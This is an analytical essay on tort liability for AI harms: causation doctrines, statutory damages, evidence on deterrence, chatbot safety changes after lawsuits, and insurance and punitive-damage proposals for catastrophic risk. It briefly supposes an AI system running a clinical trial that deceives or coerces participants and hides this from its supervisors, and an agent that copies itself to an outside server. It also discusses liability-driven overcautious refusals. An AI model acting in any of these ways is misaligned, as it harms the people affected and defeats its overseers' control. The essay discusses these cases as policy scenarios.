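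Most chatbot users know which product they used, so they have little need for market-share liability. The rule might be more useful in cases involving anonymous text or images, such as a fake emergency warning that any of several models could have written. But the drug DES was chemically the same whoever made it, whereas AI models differ in how often they produce dangerous material. A developer with 40% of the market might account for 10% of the fake warnings, or for 70%.

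English law made its best-known exception in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after several employers carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not determine whose asbestos had started each cancer, so each employer could truthfully say that another employer's asbestos was probably the cause. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk.

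*Fairchild* would probably not help someone who blames a chatbot for depression. The workers in that case knew that asbestos had made them ill but could not prove whose asbestos it was. The depression claim is closer to *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), in which doctors gave a premature baby too much oxygen and he went blind, but four other conditions could also have blinded him. The Lords refused to infer that the oxygen was responsible and ordered a new trial. Depression can likewise have different kinds of cause, such as childhood abuse, bereavement or a chatbot. The *Fairchild* exception might apply to a patient whose delusions certainly came from conversations with two chatbots, if nobody could tell which was responsible.

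### A lost chance

Some courts let a claimant recover damages for losing a chance of a better outcome. Washington State's Supreme Court allowed such a claim in *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), and many American states now accept them in medical cases, as French courts do. In the English case *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay in treating his cancer cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment.

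If a medical chatbot gave the same false reassurance, a court following the American approach could award 17% of the loss, or $170,000 on a loss of $1 million. Survival statistics make that calculation possible. There are no comparable figures for how much a chatbot's timely referral reduces a particular teenager's risk of suicide, so any percentage would be close to a guess.

English courts are more willing to value a lost financial chance. The graduate who turned down a job because a chatbot misinformed her about visas would first need to show that the chatbot's developer owed her a duty to protect her finances. She would also have to prove that, with correct information, she would have taken the job. The court could then treat the visa officer's decision as a chance, so a 40% prospect of a visa would reduce her damages but not defeat her claim.

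### Paying everyone a share

Proportional liability applies the same arithmetic to a past injury. Suppose 100 users of a chatbot become ill and each loses $100,000. Thirty of them would have stayed well without it, but nobody can say which thirty. The chance that the chatbot made any given user ill is 30%, so under the usual rule all 100 claims may fail and the company pays nothing for $3 million of damage. Under a proportional rule, each user recovers $30,000 and the company pays the full $3 million.

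The total is right, but every individual award is wrong. The 30 people the product hurt receive $900,000 between them, less than a third of what they lost. The other 70 receive $2.1 million for illnesses the product did not cause. This is a serious objection if tort law is meant to make wrongdoers repair the harm they did to particular people, but it matters less if tort law is meant to make companies pay for the harm their products cause.

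Claimants with strong cases may object too. If 60 of the 100 would have been well, the usual rule gives all 100 full compensation, $10 million in total, while the proportional rule cuts that to $6 million. A legislature could apply the proportional rule only below 50%, but companies would then pay the right amount for weak claims and too much for strong ones.

A court also needs a reliable percentage. If the true number in the example is 15 and an expert persuades the judge that it is 30, the company pays twice what it should. It could just as easily pay too little, because the relative-risk formula can badly understate causation. Small probabilities could also bring huge numbers of claims. A million depressed users with a 2% probability of causation would each be entitled to $2,000, and examining one user's illness could easily cost more than that.

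English law briefly took this approach for mesothelioma. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords held each employer that had increased the risk liable for only a proportionate share of the damages. Parliament restored full liability within months because many employers no longer existed, so victims would have lost part of their compensation. That reversal covers only mesothelioma. It would also be harder to separate a chatbot's influence from the rest of someone's life than it was to divide liability among employers who had all exposed the same worker to asbestos.

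### Fixed sums

Statutory damages avoid the percentage because legislators set an amount for each violation. For the roughly 480,000 books in the Anthropic settlement, the ordinary minimum of $750 a work comes to $360 million, and the maximum for wilful infringement, $150,000 a work, comes to $72 billion. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, probably more out of fear that a jury would choose a figure far up that range than because of any estimate of lost book sales.

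Illinois's biometric privacy law sets damages of $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue without proving any injury beyond the violation itself. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the court held that each scan of an employee's fingerprint is a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion to 9,500 workers. Legislators changed the law the next year so that each person can recover only once.

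The totals can exceed what a defendant can pay. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition system from billions of photographs taken from the internet, settled claims under the Illinois law and others in 2025 by giving the class a 23% stake, valued at about $52 million. The Constitution limits the size of awards, but the limit is vague. In *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), a federal appeals court set aside a $925 million award, which came to $500 for each of 1.85 million automated phone calls, and told the trial judge to consider whether the total was unconstitutionally large.

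California's SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots and has been in force since January 2026, lets anyone injured by a violation recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Claimants must still show some injury, but they can recover the $1,000 without showing its value in money. Among other duties, operators must give users they know are minors a reminder to take a break at least once every three hours. A teenager whose chatbot missed one reminder a day for a year could claim $365,000 if a court counts each missed reminder as a violation, or $1,000 if it counts the whole year's failure as one.

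## Does the threat of liability make companies more careful?

If a chatbot company expects to pay $1,000 for every break reminder it fails to send, it will probably check that its reminders work. Economists have built a theory of tort law on this kind of calculation. In their view, damages are useful mainly because companies that expect to pay them will prevent some of the harm.

### A $4 million precaution

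Suppose the company behind Ms Hale's medicine app could prevent $10 million of expected harm (the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability) by paying pharmacists $4 million to check its dosage answers. If the company has to pay for all the harm its app does, it will order the check because it expects to save $6 million. Judges sometimes use the same comparison to decide what counts as careless. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand asked whether a precaution would have cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

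Now suppose that victims can prove only 30% of the harm. The check saves the company $3 million in damages but still costs $4 million, so a company that cares only about money skips it, as it would at any share below 40%. If the check cost $1 million, the company would still order it. So when victims can prove only part of the harm, liability still gives companies a reason to take precautions, but only those that cost less than the provable harm they prevent. Companies may also be less willing to study their products' effects, because claimants could get the studies in discovery.

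Real companies also pay lawyers, lose customers after bad publicity and answer to regulators, so damages are only part of what they fear.

### Multiplying the damages

A court could restore the incentive by multiplying every award by 1/0.3, or about 3.33. A claimant who proved a loss of $300,000 would receive $1 million, and the company's expected bill would rise from $3 million to the full $10 million. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue for this reason that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

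Courts seldom use punitive damages to make up for victims who lack proof, because they reserve them for outrageous conduct. A company that was merely careless would not have to pay them. Calandrillo (2012) sees no economic justification for requiring outrageous conduct. English courts are stricter still, but one of their few exceptions, from *Rookes v Barnard* (1964), applies when a defendant calculated that its profit would exceed any compensation.

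The US Constitution is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be lawful. A multiplier of 3.33 would stay under that limit, but if victims could prove only 5% of the harm, the multiplier would have to be 20. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. The economists' multiplier is very similar, because it charges the company for harm that other people could not prove.

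Even a court willing to multiply awards would need to know the 30% figure. If it guessed 10%, the company would pay for three times the harm it had done. If no claimant can prove their case, as could easily happen with depression, the court has no award to multiply.

### Doctors and damage caps

The most thorough tests of whether liability makes people more careful come from medicine. American states have capped malpractice damages at different times, so researchers can compare patients in states with and without caps. If liability makes doctors more careful, patients in states with caps should fare worse.

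Studies of medical malpractice mostly find no link between the threat of liability and better care. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies. Of the 20 that examined deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. An editorial in the same journal, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), argues that the review may have been biased towards finding no link because it pooled subtle legal reforms with different measures, such as insurance premiums.

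A newer review, funded by a hospital association, reaches much the same result. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) assessed more than 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering do not generally make patients' outcomes worse. They warn that a study can find no effect simply because its estimates are imprecise.

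The strongest evidence for deterrence is *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022), which found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped damages. According to the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom's review in Jotwell, an earlier draft compared five states that introduced caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not, and reported 10% to 15% more preventable injuries in the states with caps. Deaths did not noticeably rise, and injuries increased gradually, which might explain why earlier studies of deaths soon after a reform missed the effect.

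That increase is surprisingly large. Engstrom notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that insurance usually pays when they win. If half of those who sue receive money, doctors' insurers compensate about one victim in a hundred. Under the economists' model, reducing such a small threat should have little effect. Doctors may fear lawsuits far more than the sums justify, or, as Zabinski and Black concede, something else may have changed in those five states.

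The standard of care the law sets may matter more than the size of the damages. In *Does medical malpractice law improve health care quality*, Frakes and Jena (2016) found signs that treatment improved where states began to hold doctors to a higher clinical standard, but no sign that it got worse where states capped damages. If AI developers respond the same way, a court could do more good by specifying which tests a careful developer runs than by doubling the award.

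### Drivers, directors and students

Under no-fault car insurance, injured people claim from an insurer and careless drivers escape some or all of their liability. In *Does Tort Deter?*, van Rooij and Brownlee (2021) count six studies in which fatal accidents rose by 2% to 15% under no-fault rules and five that found no effect. One of the six, Cohen and Dehejia's *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, used data from every American state for 1970 to 1998 and estimated an increase of about 6%. (NBER's 2003 summary of the working paper, *Auto Insurance and Traffic Fatalities*, gives 10%.) But the study that covered the widest range of accidents found no effect. Drivers can also be hurt in the accidents they cause, so the threat of a lawsuit adds less to their caution than it might to that of a software company's managers, who would not be hurt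 themselves if their product led to a wrong dose.

In *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?* (2012), Cardi, Penfield and Yoon surveyed about 700 first-year law students on how likely they were to take various risks, such as lending house guests a boat without life jackets. Each student read one of three descriptions of the law (no liability, a possible criminal fine, or a possible lawsuit) or no description at all. The threat of a fine made students more cautious, but the threat of a lawsuit had little or no effect. John Goldberg, a torts scholar, points out in another Jotwell review that students given the lawsuit version read that there were "no laws or rules against" the conduct. They may have understood the damages as a fee for something permitted, whereas real tort law treats carelessness as a wrong.

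Company directors provide the clearest evidence that liability deters, and they are a better model for AI executives than motorists are. Van Rooij and Brownlee describe seven studies in which directors with insurance against shareholders' suits took more risks. Their companies were more likely to overpay for acquisitions, for instance, and to have to restate their earnings. But companies choose how much insurance to buy, and a board that plans something risky may well buy more, so the insurance may not have caused the extra risk-taking.

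In a laboratory game described in the same review, damages equal to the harm did not stop cooperation between players from breaking down. Damages worked only when claims were likely enough to go ahead or when the experimenters tripled the amount. That result supports the multiplier, but research on crime suggests that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity, and that punishment starts to deter only when its probability reaches roughly 25% to 40%. If companies respond the same way, rules that make harm easier to prove would deter them more than huge awards in a few cases.

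*Incentivized Torts* (Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard, 2021) found, in experiments with more than 200 people, that group liability could encourage harmful conduct and lead people to seek out as many fellow wrongdoers as possible. If ten developers split a $10 million damages bill equally, each pays only $1 million. Courts that apply market-share liability to AI would have to watch for this effect.

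van Rooij and Brownlee conclude that, outside the boardroom, the research proves neither that tort deters nor that it fails to. Most of it also measures what happens when legislators reduce an existing threat. AI companies face a new one.

### What AI companies changed

Several chatbot safeguards appeared soon after lawsuits.

| Date | Change | Lawsuits by then | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
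| October 2024 | Character.AI restricts sexual conversations with minors | Megan Garcia's, filed the same day | Publicity about her son's death |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines', filed on 26 August | Two state attorneys general; press reports |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chats for under-18s | Several by families | A federal inquiry; a Senate bill; press reports |
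| February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o | Many that blamed this model | OpenAI already had newer models |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Dozens | California's law on companion chatbots |
| October 2026 | OpenAI limits answers about weapons and past mass attacks | Several over shootings | Criticism from a child-safety group |

The timing suggests that lawsuits mattered. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that Character.AI announced its first restrictions on the day Garcia sued. Belanger (2025), in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage*, reports that OpenAI published a promise to do better on the day the Raines sued. Both companies had probably begun planning their responses before the suits were filed. They may have expected to be sued, which is how deterrence is supposed to work, or they may have been reacting to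 the deaths themselves.

The companies give reasons other than the lawsuits for these changes. Harrison Dupré, in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*, notes that Character.AI's announcement of the ban cited news reports and regulators' questions but not the lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, was investigating seven companies at the time, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. In *Introducing parental controls* (2025), OpenAI credits advice from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose offices were then reviewing its plan to restructure. It does not mention the Raines.

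A defendant's silence about a lawsuit is weak evidence, because any lawyer would advise it. American courts generally do not let claimants use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, because that would discourage defendants from making repairs. But California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule does not apply to strict product liability claims, which the families are also bringing.

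Leila Turner-Scott first told journalists how her son, Sam Nelson, died after ChatGPT advised him on mixing drugs. According to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, Meetali Jain, the lawyer who helped to bring Garcia's case, told Turner-Scott that going public had not made OpenAI change course but that suing could. This is one case, described by a lawyer to a prospective client. Suits also generate publicity and may prompt legislation, so their effects are hard to separate from those of other pressures.

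A statute may partly explain the safety features in ChatGPT for Teens. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) describes a prompt to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours. California's SB 243 already required similar reminders for minors who use companion chatbots. The cause of the October change is harder to identify. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report for 2027, and families of school-shooting victims in British Columbia had sued the company earlier in the year.

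It is also unclear how much safer the products became. The 2025 controls apply only after a teenager accepts a parent's invitation, and a teenager who is hiding his distress may not accept. The 2026 version fixes part of this problem by estimating users' ages and applying safeguards automatically. But *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, the child-safety group that had called the parental controls a good starting point, found that ChatGPT for Teens failed in five key areas.

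Character.AI's ban was a more serious step. SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that the company would lose about 10% of its 20 million users because of it. As recently as that August, its chief executive had defended the app by pointing to its disclaimers.

### When caution costs too much

Liability can also make a company too careful, because users can sue it for a wrong answer but rarely for refusing to answer. Suppose the medicine app could refuse all dosage questions. That would prevent $2 million of harm but deprive users of answers worth $5 million to them, a net loss to society of $3 million. The company would still gain $1.5 million if it avoided $2 million in liability and lost only $500,000 in subscriptions.

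The best evidence that the threat of liability makes companies more careful comes from medicine. Some doctors practice "defensive medicine", ordering unnecessary tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe studies in which American military doctors ordered fewer diagnostic procedures for active-duty patients, who cannot sue them. A study of births found no evidence of worse results. Across all the research, though, the effect of legal reforms on testing is mixed.

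For search engines, we have only a prediction so far. *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says* (Manic, 2026) predicts that, after the Munich ruling against Google, answer engines will become cautious and stop naming businesses they might confuse with others. An honest plumber who shares a name with a fraudster could then be left out of the answers and never find out why.

Restrictions on chatbots can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Jain welcomed Character.AI's ban but complained that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young users who had come to depend on its chatbots. Adult ChatGPT users also objected to OpenAI's new safeguards and demanded to be treated like adults.

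Small companies may find liability hardest to bear, because much of the cost does not shrink with the number of customers. A $4 million safety check costs a developer with 40 million users 10 cents each, and one with 400,000 users $10 each. A start-up may also have to settle a weak claim because it can't afford to fight. That could leave the market to a few large developers, although van Rooij and Brownlee report that older research on product liability and innovation was inconclusive. (Some small firms may instead ignore the threat, since they could never pay a large award.)

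Liability can also produce warnings instead of safer products. AEI, a Washington think tank, defends the *Walters* ruling, arguing that it encourages AI companies to warn users repeatedly and to work hard to reduce errors. AEI adds that the ruling gives journalists a reason to check what a chatbot tells them.

The weakness in this argument is that warnings are cheap. If a $10,000 disclaimer is enough to win, as Judge Cason's first ground suggests, a company gains nothing in court by spending another $4 million on accuracy. Her negligence ruling does give companies a reason to improve accuracy, but mainly until they match other developers. Still, customers prefer accurate chatbots, and Riehl received other warnings besides the general disclaimer.

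A disclaimer should protect a company less when its product physically injures someone. Under the current Restatement, a manufacturer cannot just warn about a danger that it could reasonably have designed out of its product. Ms Hale could therefore argue that the app should have checked its doses against a pharmacist's reference, regardless of any warning in the small print. When the harm is a false accusation, no similar rule requires the developer to fix the product before relying on a disclaimer.

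## Can liability deter a catastrophe caused by an advanced AI system?

The company behind Ms Hale's app could probably afford to compensate everyone it injured. A developer whose model helped terrorists spread a virus, or whose agents shut down a country's hospitals, might owe far more than it could pay. Economists have long seen this as a reason for governments to set safety rules in advance instead of relying on lawsuits.

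### Lawsuits or rules

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell gave four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He thought that companies' better knowledge and the lower running costs of lawsuits generally favour liability, but that regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay or would never face a suit. He expected most serious risks to need both.

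AI developers know far more about their models than any government does. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that regulators would have to guess the risks and costs of each rule, and would make some too strict and others too lax. Rules also work best when they enforce safety practices that already exist, but nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable model reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for better safety methods.

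But liability can also discourage a developer from collecting evidence that claimants could use. Ramakrishnan gives the example of open models. A developer can keep a model on its own servers and log who uses it, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that define it, for anyone to download. If the developer publishes the weights, victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attackers used. The need to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to publish the weights, which is the riskier option.

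A developer could escape liability for other reasons. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the victim of an attack may never learn that AI helped to write the malware. Some chains of events are also too indirect. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI hurries to stay ahead and releases something dangerous. No court could plausibly hold Meta liable for the result. After the worst catastrophes, there might be no working courts to hear a claim.

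RAND finds that existing American tort law exposes careless developers to substantial liability for large harms that reach court. A developer that skips the industry's leading safety practices increases its exposure. It may also be liable when someone else misuses its model, but courts have barely considered that question and states may answer it differently.

A liability system costs little to run until somebody is hurt, while a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. This favours liability in an industry with thousands of small companies and few accidents. It matters much less for the most advanced AI, which only a handful of companies develop.

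### A $1 trillion harm and a $50 billion firm

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion is about to release a model that has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion. The developer cannot lose more than it has, so its expected liability is only 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million. If a $200 million precaution would remove the risk, buying it would save society $800 million on net. But the developer would lose $150 million, so if it cares only about money, it would not buy it.

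Economists call such a company judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages a court might award. Better evidence would not help, because the example already assumes that the victims can prove everything. Multiplying the damages would not help either, because the company could not pay even the original award.

Once the harm exceeds a company's assets, the company also has little reason to care how much larger the harm gets. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% risk of doing $1 trillion of damage, and the other, which is more profitable, has a 1% risk of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer chooses the more profitable release, since either disaster would bankrupt it.

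He argues that negligence works better here, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose the $50 billion firm could halve its risk for $40 million. It would not do so under strict liability, because the precaution would save it only $25 million. Under negligence, the firm would take the precaution if a court would accept it as reasonable care, since that would save the whole $50 million.

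Negligence still does not give the firm enough financial reason to take the $200 million precaution, however, because it has only $50 million of expected liability to avoid. One of Ramakrishnan's examples has the same problem. A developer with $5 billion faces a 2% risk of causing $200 billion of harm, and he says negligence gives it a significant incentive to spend $200 million on the best available safety measures. But its expected liability with no precautions is 2% of its $5 billion, or $100 million. The threat of damages could justify the $50 million safety programme in his example, but not the $200 million one.

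Ramakrishnan accepts that tort law alone cannot deter harms this large, and he thinks it could make matters worse. A developer that already faces a ruinous claim might "gamble for resurrection" by taking more risks, since success could save it and another disaster would cost it little more. It could, for example, race faster to build a more powerful model.

How many developers are in this position depends on the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers a liability of $20 billion, which he thinks is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay it. Start-ups have fewer assets that creditors could sell, because much of their value lies in code, reputation and staff who can leave. For a $1 trillion harm, even these large companies'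 stock market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, because the shares would probably collapse once the company had caused a catastrophe.

The arithmetic may also understate how much executives fear a 0.1% chance of ruin, in which they would lose their jobs, reputations and much of their own wealth. Trout thinks inability to pay matters less for the big developers than their race for market share and their founders' optimism.

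### Oil wells, small firms and Character.AI

According to the American Economic Association, a 2001 Texas law made oil and gas firms buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets, so they could no longer avoid liability through bankruptcy. Insurers set the premiums partly by each driller's safety record. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and that those firms produced less. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records.

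This is good evidence that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the damage, and that compulsory insurance can correct this. But insurers had thousands of earlier wells to learn from, and they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes.

Companies can also arrange to be unable to pay damages. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated in 1990 that attempts to evade liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980 in American industries that exposed workers to slow-acting hazards such as carcinogens. The figure is uncertain because other changes may have favoured small firms in those industries. A large AI developer could similarly move its riskiest experiments into a subsidiary with few assets, although the cost of computing makes it hard to keep frontier research in a small company.

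Character.AI's bankruptcy is a small example of what claimants face when a company runs out of money. The company filed for protection from its creditors on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it had more than $50 million of debt and blamed high development costs, not lawsuits. It was still facing investigations by American states and private suits alleging that its chatbots pushed children to suicide and self-harm, according to a 2026 report on the auction in The News International.

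The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says a firm called Smirks and Pangs won the chatbot platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for some of its legal claims. The bankruptcy court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

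In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders and the lawyers running the case usually get paid before people with ordinary damages claims. If $10 million were left for $60 million of ordinary claims, a family with a $6 million judgment would receive $1 million. Judges also commonly let a buyer take over a business free of earlier claims, so if Character.AI went bankrupt, its chatbots could keep running under a new owner while families pursued what remained of the old company. The families might still recover from its insurers, or from Google, which Megan Garcia sued alongside Character.AI.

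Bankruptcy can affect the evidence too. Smirks and Pangs will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18. That protects children's privacy, but families who have not yet sued can use those conversations in court only if somebody preserves them.

### Charging for a near miss

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe leaves them unable to pay. If a model causes a loss its developer can afford, but in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster too large to insure, the court would award ordinary compensation plus punitive damages for the risk of that disaster. Weil would combine this with strict liability.

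His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. When it can't find enough volunteers honestly, it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug harms 100 participants, who each lose $100,000. A jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

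The award depends heavily on how likely the near miss was, which the example leaves out. The $50 billion firm above has $1 billion of expected harm but only $50 million of expected liability, a gap of $950 million. If its model has a 10% chance of causing a near miss that leads to a successful lawsuit, the court must award $9.5 billion to close the gap. If the chance is 1%, the award must be $95 billion, which is more than the firm is worth.

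The proposal could still do some good if the chance of a near miss is 1%. A near miss that took everything the firm had would then add $500 million to its expected liability. That is enough to justify the $200 million precaution, provided it prevents near misses as well as catastrophes, but not an $800 million precaution that would still be worth buying for society. If the chance of a near miss is below about 0.3%, the firm will not buy even the $200 million precaution.

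### Objections to Weil's proposal

American courts could not award these damages under present law. Weil would not require recklessness, and the award in his clinical trial example is 200 times the compensation, far above the usual constitutional limit. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his paper, Weil adds that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on a risk that never materialised.

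*TXO v. Alliance* (1993) is a partial precedent. The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on an actual loss of $19,000, and the leading opinion considered the harm the defendant's scheme could have done to its intended victim. It gave the example of a man who fires into a crowd and breaks only a pair of glasses. But the defendant in *TXO* had acted in bad faith. Also, under *Philip Morris v. Williams*, juries cannot punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it.

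Weil replies that his damages serve the accepted purpose of deterring conduct that compensation alone would not deter enough. State courts could drop the requirement of recklessness, though he thinks the change is more likely to come by statute. A statute could not override the constitutional limits. It could impose a civil penalty instead, but the Constitution separately forbids excessive fines.

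Critics also doubt that a jury could estimate the risk. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and another at 0.02%, the award could be $2 billion or $200 million, and neither expert has past catastrophes to base an estimate on. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury is better placed than a regulator to make it because the jury has seen how the system failed. His reply is fair, but a regulator can require a particular safety test without choosing between the two figures, since the test may be worth its cost at either one.

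The hardest objection to answer is that some near misses leave nobody with a claim. An AI agent might copy itself to an outside server and run there for an hour before engineers shut it down. If it did no damage, nobody could sue for compensation, so a court would have no award to add punitive damages to. Even when there is a victim, as in the Hugging Face attack, the loss may be too small to be worth a lawsuit unless the law already provides for a huge award.

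Developers might also prevent lawsuits without preventing catastrophes. In the clinical trial example, a developer could add a filter that blocks dishonest recruitment messages and leave the model just as likely to deceive people in other ways. When a reader of his summary raised a similar worry, Weil replied that the award should depend on how much the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. He concedes that his system would work poorly if developers expected few near misses.

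In an economic model by Chen and colleagues, making developers pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can benefit society. But when research can target extreme risks separately from ordinary ones, no liability rule is fully efficient, and regulation that limits the extreme risks can do better.

### Who would insure the risk?

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. They would then start paying for the risk when they deployed a model, whether or not a near miss followed. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy. Weil and Arnold (2025) stress that insurance probably won't make companies bear these costs unless they are also liable for the harm.

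Insurance premiums alone would not give the firm enough financial reason to take the precaution. If the $50 billion firm bought the full $20 billion of cover that Trout thinks possible, a fair premium would be about $20 million. The firm's total expected cost would rise from $50 million to $70 million, still far below the $200 million cost of the precaution. The insurer's power to refuse cover or require safety measures would matter more than the premium.

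Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would use that power well, because cyber insurers mostly did not. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers had little data. They relied on questionnaires that missed technical details and often set premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so better security seldom lowered the premium. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised them. Insurers know even less about the worst AI risks and have no agreed list of safeguards to require. Schwarcz and Wolff expect insurers to reduce their customers' legal exposure without making AI systems much safer.

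Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more hopeful about the same history, crediting nervous cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second check when someone logs in) standard. Both accounts could be right, since insurers can spread a simple precaution already known to work, but discovering how to control a new kind of AI system is much harder.

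Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes a narrower scheme. A few leading developers would have to carry insurance only against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer they owned together. One developer's disaster would then cost the others money, so each would have a reason to watch the rest. A developer could not meet the requirement just by setting up its own insurer.

Ordinary business insurance leaves most of this risk uncovered. According to Trout, brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, such as false answers and copyright claims. But those policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they cap what the insurer pays for a single event. Some insurers are now excluding AI risks more generally. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has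 written exclusions for generative AI that they can add to general liability policies. But start-ups are competing to offer dedicated AI cover, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI whose author works for one of them.

Wider liability could also make insurance more expensive for everyone. Geistfeld notes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many injured people already have health insurance, so a developer's policy would often cover the same loss twice. Customers would pay for the duplicate coverage through higher prices. This objection applies mainly to ordinary injuries, since few people have insurance that could still pay their claims after a $1 trillion disaster.

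### The nuclear model

Nuclear power is the usual precedent for insuring a rare catastrophe. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and after a serious accident at any plant they must all pay into a shared fund. The insurance and the fund together now provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to deal with any larger loss.

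The arrangement ensures that victims receive some money quickly, but the limit weakens deterrence. If a similar law capped the $50 billion firm's liability at $16 billion, its expected liability would fall from $50 million to $16 million.

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) suggested that the Act might be a good model for AI. Weil disagrees. He thinks a cap on liability is tolerable for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but that nobody can yet write rules that would make a highly capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes themselves or pay an insurer to bear it.

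Somebody must still pay for losses too large for any company or insurer to cover. Tran notes that governments sometimes act as insurers of last resort for nuclear accidents, but questions whether taxpayers should support AI companies the same way when the public benefit is less clear than for vaccines or clean energy. A government guarantee could also make developers less careful, unless the government charged for it according to the risk.

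### Bills to widen or limit liability

American legislators have proposed changes in both directions. The table lists some of the main measures, and those marked "pending or lapsed" do not appear to have become law.

| Measure | Main effect on developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety duties, with state lawsuits over catastrophic harm | Vetoed in September 2024 |
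| California SB 53 | Must publish information about risks and safeguards; penalties of up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations | Signed in December 2025 |
| Rhode Island S 358 | Strict liability for some injuries to people who were not using the model | Pending or lapsed |
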